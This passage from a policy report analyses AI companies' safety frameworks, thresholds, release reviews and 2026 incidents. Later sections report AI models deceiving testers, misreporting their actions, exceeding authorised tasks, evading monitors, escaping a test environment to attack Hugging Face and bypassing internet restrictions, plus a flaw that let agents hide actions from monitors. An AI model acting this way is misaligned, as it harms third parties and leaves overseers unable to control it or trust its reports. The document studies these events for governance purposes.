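| Capability thresholds | "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)" | "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | Deciding case by case what counts as moderate |
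| Tests | "For each in-scope model, capability and alignment evaluations" | "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" | Choosing the tests after seeing the model |
| Required safeguards | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | "We broadly expect to lead the industry" | Weak safeguards, if rivals' are weaker |
| Who decides | "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" | "The CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" | Management approving its own assessment |
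| Exceptions | "the only redactions to the Risk Report will be those necessary" for legal reasons | "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | Changing a safeguard first and disclosing it later |
| Amendment | "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT" | "prior to or on its effective date" | Publishing a change only on the day it takes effect |
| Publication | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" those listed | Withholding material for unlisted reasons |

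A safety framework covers only the threats it lists. Anthropic's lists four, which are help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks by users are not on the list, so a model would not reach a threshold through hacking skill alone. The research threshold nominally covers energy, robotics and weapons too, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

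A threshold is easiest to enforce when someone outside the company could check whether a model had reached it. An auditor could check the factor of five by comparing the cost of running a model with the cost of the researchers it replaced, but would have no comparable way to check for "moderate" subterfuge.

Precise rules on testing make lapses visible. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It could identify these lapses because the first version of its policy was specific about intervals and methods. The company then extended the interval from three months to six and stopped committing to particular tests in advance, arguing that rushed tests were worse and that the best tests change too quickly to specify. Both arguments are reasonable, but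 a company that chooses its tests after seeing a model can choose those least likely to reveal a problem.

A promise to maintain existing safeguards sets a minimum that staff can check, whereas an expectation of leading the industry sets no such minimum because it depends on what other developers do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework also recommends that the whole industry adopt much stricter safeguards for the most capable models, including controls that even the chief executive could not get around. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

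Management normally approves the Risk Report, the periodic assessment in which Anthropic explains why it considers its models' risks acceptable. The board and the Trust have to approve it only when marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. A decision that rests "partly" on marginal risk, but in which it doesn't play a major role, requires extra disclosure at most. The Trust therefore can't veto every decision that takes rivals into account, and management is the first to judge how large a role marginal risk played.

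Version 3.4 has no formal procedure for granting exceptions, but the company can still depart from the policy through interpretation, because the responsible scaling officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". A drafter who wanted departures to be rare could require a written reason, an expiry date and immediate notice to the board for each one.

The rule on amendments stops an executive from rewriting the policy alone, but it does not guarantee outsiders a chance to object before a change takes effect. Employees are more likely than outsiders to notice what a published report leaves out. Anthropic must show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns if the public version is misleading. Until July, it had to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance. The company attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity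 of some of the material.

### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Anthropic's wording is fairly firm for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, the passages supporting it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

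Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had written down for each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
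| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, has by far the largest gap between the median and the ceiling. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. This makes governance a promising area for policy staff, because they can point to a clause that a competitor has already accepted.

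The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its responsible scaling officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. It was also often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

These percentages measure companies' written commitments rather than their safety. A company could score well while ignoring its own promises, and would score badly if it had good practices but hadn't documented them. Scores also depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after it was scored, so its score may not apply to the current text.

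### How a framework loses force

Vague wording was common in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development, so a company that skipped those steps would hardly be breaking its commitments.

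Precise wording with a demanding procedure for changing it would deal better than vague wording with both the problems of vagueness and the risk of setting a wrong threshold. That risk is still a reason for some vagueness. Anthropic's first policy treated early signs that a model could copy itself and operate independently as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company concluded that such abilities, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards, and replaced the trigger with a requirement for further testing. If the original clause had been impossible to change, staff might have spent months defending against a minor risk.

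Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors do less. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Without such a clause, a careful company could lose ground to competitors without making anyone safer. But if several companies have one, each can cite the others' weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own, as Stelling and colleagues also point out.

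Drafters can use the same device to encourage more caution. Under version 3.4, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to match or exceed it. This clause is weaker than it first appears, because the company does not have to delay a model while it makes that effort.

**Late amendments.** A company can also loosen a requirement just before it would apply. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under state control, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. It argued that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping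 them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal one anyway. The argument may be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed its view of the risk or could not meet the standard in time.

An amendment that loosens a requirement should not apply to any model already in testing. Companies could still correct mistakes, but they would gain less from last-minute changes.

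Laws in California and the European Union now refer to safety frameworks, and a company can respond to them with a document separate from its main safety policy. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for doing this. He argues, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the company's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of models inside the company. Anthropic says it has two documents to keep the main policy focused on the most serious risks. The drafters of two such documents have to decide which one contains the promises that a regulator can enforce.

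### What Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed about pausing

The original policy included a commitment to pause training if safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Later versions kept this principle but changed many of the thresholds and tests.

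Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model above the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

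Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

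The argument is plausible, but by the policy's own account, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the commitment in anticipation of a conflict between pausing and safety.

Supporters reply that the old commitment was never absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment. One critic replied to the post that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and had invited the critic to hold Anthropic to it.

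Both can be right, since a text may contain an escape clause that staff rarely mention. The escape clause also weakens the case for the rewrite, because the old policy already allowed Anthropic to continue in the face of reckless competition if it changed its commitment openly and explained why. Under the new policy, continuing is the default in most circumstances and critics have to argue that the company should stop, which is a large difference for a policy adviser.

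The rewrite added regular Risk Reports, which cover the company's overall risk and not just one new model, and a published Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for improving safeguards. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic records what happens to them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that it aimed, by January 2027, to have an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that would match its outside testers, and that it met this goal in October 2026. In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz counts the reports, the Roadmap and the approval points for major advances as the parts most likely to matter. But he considers the whole framework a "plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change it at any time.

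In April Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. This did not change its obligations, but staff who favoured a pause could now cite the sentence.

### The AI research threshold in 2026

The most revealing test of the new policy concerned AI systems that speed up AI research. The fear is that better models could help build still better ones faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for this risk twice within five months, and by November it had declared the threshold met.

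#### What the threshold means

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling each researcher's productivity. In April Anthropic settled on the first meaning, which sets a higher threshold because doubling each researcher's output does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

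The July text provides two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", has several parts:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.
2. The comparison is both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI.
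3. It must be plausible that the automation of research explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
4. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy gives a numerical example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one. Effective scale would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold, because each year's growth multiplies the last.

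The July amendment also excluded a case that the earlier wording had left open. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. It reasoned that AI assistance might then only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, which would not signal runaway improvement. That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but the change narrowed the definition about five weeks before the company reported on whether it had met the threshold.

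#### The August report and METR's review

METR had already criticised Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence, including its sample size and framing. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

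Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, explains that the company was less confident than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests. A test that every new model passes can't measure how much better the latest one is. By then, Claude wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that AI made its research significantly faster but did not believe the speed had doubled.

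METR then spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. One main source was a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

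These figures do not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Both ranges include values well below two, and METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence on AI's role that METR found most convincing, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went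 further. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

#### The statement of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and in an early November version of its prospectus it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card reporting its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

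*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the system card and the prospectus do not contradict each other, since the first concerned one model and the second concerned the direction of the company's research. The policy allowed both conclusions because Anthropic's expectations counted as well as its observations. If the threshold had required an observed doubling, the company could have waited for more evidence.

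The word "expect" made the threshold more cautious, but it also gave management discretion over when to declare it met. METR thought the July models might already have crossed it, and Anthropic made its determination almost four months later. The company acknowledged in its early November prospectus that it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Staff who favour less caution could also reasonably object to the word, because a mistaken forecast might lead the company to adopt expensive safeguards for models that do not yet exist.

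#### What the text required and what Anthropic chose

The policy required Anthropic to discuss in its Risk Report whether it had crossed its thresholds, so it could not ignore the question in August. The policy did not require METR's investigation, which produced the evidence that most challenged Anthropic's August conclusion that no model was above the AI research threshold. It requires an outside review if the report covers a model above that threshold and has significant redactions, or if the Trust requests one. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said the company had started the investigation earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate.

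The redactions were also largely a choice. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help others to accelerate. Helping others to accelerate is a real safety concern, but the policy does not let outsiders judge how much of the redacted material raises that concern.

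Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to plans including ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and closer checks on its models' behaviour. Some of this work was already under way, including the security projects, which the company had launched by April. The policy does not require the company to finish the rest before it trains another model.

Meeting the threshold also did not require a pause. Anthropic would have had to delay if it had clear evidence of a significant lead, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading US companies as often only a few months apart. The other duty to delay would have applied only if there were strong evidence that all competitors at that level could make a convincing safety case.

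About three weeks after the determination, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. It moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. New models will also have to wait 14 days before they can help develop their successors, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). Amodei presented the delay as a precaution rather than a duty under the policy. The threshold may have influenced the decision by giving staff a recognised reason to ask for more time, but Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, and outside pressure was growing.

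The policy's wording also leaves a gap, because it requires an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall progress and future models, but maintained that its newest released model had not crossed it. The company could therefore argue that its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, does not need an outside review. Anthropic is considering further changes to the policy, so its staff could close the gap by requiring the review as soon as the company declares the threshold met, whichever model or forecast led to the decision.

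## Applying the rules to releases, internal use and customers

Staff apply the safety framework each time a model nears release, and policy staff have more influence at some steps than at others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out most of the company's steps and shows how a release decision normally proceeds. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so advisers may need to check the current text.

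### From test results to release

Staff begin with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. Staff summarise the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model cause harm.

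If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, asks for further tests or proposes stricter conditions. Executives make the decision, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

Staff also have to draft the system card, which reports how they tested the model, what they found and which safeguards apply. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact them.

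The framework's main text does not assign any step specifically to policy staff, so the table is an inference from the work they do.

| Step | Where policy staff can enter | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Suggesting misuse scenarios and outside testers | Safeguards, by showing which risks need them |
| Draft system card | Writing and editing the text | Disclosure of failures and doubts |
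| Safety Advisory Group | Sitting on the group or sending it a paper | Access and safeguards, through conditions on release |
| Executive decision | Briefing the executive who signs | Timing, including a delay |
| Board committee | Preparing the case and attaching any dissent | Timing, by giving the committee a reason to intervene |

An adviser usually has a better chance of narrowing a release than of delaying it. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours limiting who gets access over delaying the launch.

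OpenAI applied such conditions to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that the model might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels. It planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky.

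Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the release began two days later, starting with businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. The review process had changed the release's timing, access and safeguards, but OpenAI did not say who had proposed each condition.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI's policy team had an unusually large part in an early release decision. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but published only a small version. It feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company then followed a plan known as staged release. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and looked for misuse between stages.

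OpenAI also shared the larger versions with university researchers during those nine months. Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, several of them from the policy team, described the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Readers found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the next-largest version. A detection tool recognised about 95% of the full model's output, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

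Critics argued that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and prevented other researchers from checking its claims. Two students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, so the delay could have kept the technology from determined users for only about six months. The lack of misuse could mean that the precaution worked or that it was unnecessary. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so a similar delay would lose it much more revenue today.

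### Red teaming and system cards

Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, went on to lead OpenAI's policy research. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he writes that the teams he led started the company's external red teaming and drove its first several system cards. This is his own assessment, and colleagues in research and safety also contributed to the cards. But GPT-4's system card, published in March 2023, confirms the practices themselves. It drew on tests by more than 50 outside experts and described harmful answers they had obtained from early versions.

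Both practices outlasted Brundage's team, whose members moved to other parts of OpenAI in 2024. The practices probably lasted because they had become part of the launch routine, and customers, journalists and officials expected a card with each major model. A team that only advised on individual releases would have had less lasting effect.

A card can also contain findings that a marketing department would prefer to omit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers pushed it to. After publication, OpenAI amended the card to add that an absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings, and to correct health scores from a test it had set up wrongly.

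Outside testers may reach a less favourable view of a model than its developer does. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it behaved more as intended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings can be true because the tests measured different behaviour. An executive who saw only one would get a misleading picture, so policy staff can improve a decision by making sure the executive sees both.

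### GPT-4o and the fixed launch date

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI published the system card in August, almost three months after the release.

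The test results may still have been right. OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release, and no catastrophe followed. The process was weak because the company had committed to a launch date before it had the results, so anyone who found a serious problem would have had to argue for cancelling the launch. Policy staff can reduce this pressure by having the company set a minimum testing period and announce a launch date only after the review.

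A different weakness appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company released it because other tests and user data looked good. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

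On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company gave the model's behaviour as the reason. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

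The model persisted with difficult work better than earlier models did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI withheld the model over dishonesty and overstepping, neither of which is a capability threshold in its April 2025 framework, although the framework treats signs of deception as relevant to whether safeguards are adequate.

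Jain explained the decision to the press, but the coverage does not identify who made it. Under the framework, an executive would have made it, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. Jain had taken over the safety teams in July, at first temporarily, when they began reporting to Mia Glaese on the research side. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the new reporting line would give safety engineers an earlier say in launch decisions. The GPT-6.1 decision fits Chen's argument, but it doesn't show what would happen if the safety teams and research leadership disagreed.

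There is no public evidence that policy staff took part. They may have helped write the standard that the model failed, advised on the announcement or had no role.

OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than it might appear. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more models in the week before the announcement, and said others would follow soon. It also plans to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so most of the investment was not lost. Outside pressure was also high, and Sam Altman had recently endorsed a slower pace of development. A company with no other model to sell might have applied the same standard less strictly.

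### Why internal deployment escapes release rules

Withholding a model from customers does not stop employees from using it. According to Israel National News' *Report: OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A lower bar for internal use is partly justified because employees are fewer than customers and easier to supervise. But employees may also give a model access to source code, computing power and the training of its successors.

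*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use the most capable systems internally first, because automating AI research gives a developer an advantage that grows over time. The developer might then keep its best system from customers to protect its lead. Rules that apply only from release would then take effect late or never, and outsiders would have little evidence that the system existed.

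The primer concentrates on two dangers. A system that secretly pursued its own goals could influence the models it helped build, and a company could accumulate great power without the government noticing.

Existing law may cover more internal use than companies assume. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Policy staff can therefore widen or narrow a company's obligations when they define "deploy" in a framework or suggest wording to legislators.

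The primer recommends testing for hidden goals before a system's first internal use, limiting access to those who need it, and preparing a system card for cleared staff and government agencies. A technical team would monitor use, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. The proposal's main weakness is that its scenarios were largely theoretical because, as the primer acknowledges, little was publicly known about internal deployment in early 2025. Reviews before internal use would also slow research, including safety research.

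OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) deployed only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier of capability. It also required extra safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of models with strong hacking abilities. But OpenAI promised to publish results only for major deployments, and the framework's definitions could allow a less prominent research model to avoid full review.

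### The 2026 incidents and the authority to stop a run

In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model that only a few employees used. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so staff could reasonably have disagreed about whether it advanced the frontier or whether its use counted as large-scale.

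OpenAI was slow to connect the evidence. Agents began attacking its own systems on 9 July, but the alert that started its response came on 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI first found signs on 20 July that its agents were responsible. METR (2026) later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

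The alert came from a cybersecurity tool that detected unusual account activity. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring of model behaviour on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

Responsibility can also be unclear when an outside organisation runs the test. OpenAI reported that, during a UK AI Security Institute exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. The institute said a possible cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. The agreement between a developer and a tester should therefore specify who sets the limits, who watches the agents and who can end the test.

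#### The August pause and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The decision-makers seen in public had technical roles. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that technical staff had already said at a security conference that testing was slowing down. Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then spoke for the company. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said that staff could not continue work until it met the new requirements.

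OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI also adopted a clearer rule on escalation. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. This is valuable because stopping an expensive run is an unpopular decision for one person to make alone.

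#### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

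If the alert had the highest priority, that was about five times as long as the August rule allowed. Detection time had fallen from ten days to 15 minutes, but the decision was still slow. Policy staff could draft a rule for this case that requires the person on call to stop the run if the automatic stop fails, and a named executive to approve any restart.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, the structured argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the incident showed that it could. The company also decided not to resume training the model involved, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

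During the pause, OpenAI had other agents attack its research environment, and they found more ways to escape. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the explanation Business Standard quoted, OpenAI referred to the decision-makers only as "we", so it is unclear which executive ordered the pause and whether the board's committee or policy staff were involved.

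Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems) found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

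By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It had already introduced tests that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before employees could use it, much as Apollo Research had recommended. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Requiring that review for the most capable models would make it a dependable check.

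### Anthropic's limits on military use

A company still controls a model after release through its usage policy, which determines what customers may do with it. Anthropic tested how strong such rules are in 2026, when it refused to give the US defence department unrestricted lawful use of Claude.

Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for government customers. In 2024 it let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but kept its bans on domestic surveillance and weapons use. It won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". By then Anthropic was willing to accept almost all military uses, but it insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

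Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop the exceptions. Dario Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk. The label, which the government usually reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, restricts the use of a company's products in defence work.

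The department argued that it had no plans to use AI in either way, and that the law already prohibited illegal surveillance. It believed that an elected government should decide how to conduct military operations, and that a supplier that could object to particular uses would be unreliable in a crisis. This is a serious democratic argument, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives and other military suppliers do not normally approve each use of their products.

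Amodei replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. He also argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. To the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

If neither side expected the exceptions to affect current operations, the dispute was mainly about who would decide difficult cases later. The department wanted the government to decide them, within the law. Anthropic wanted the right to decide for itself on two kinds of use.

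Anthropic told a court that the government's response to its refusal could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. In September the department affirmed its ban on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, according to Semafor. The damage was limited, though. Business Today reported that Anthropic had expanded its government work through an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, and the company still listed its shares in November.

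OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline, so the clauses did not deny the military a capable model. That contract allowed lawful uses, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and relied partly on technical controls and its own staff to enforce the limits. After criticism, including from its employees, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's stand probably contributed to that change by drawing attention to the terms.

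Amodei made and defended the decision publicly, and little is known about what Anthropic's policy staff advised. Staff who write such clauses give the chief executive a specific position to defend, but they cannot make the company accept the loss of a customer. They can settle in advance which limits the company would keep even if it lost the contract, and write them into the contract before the customer depends on the model.

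## Setting the company's position on proposed laws

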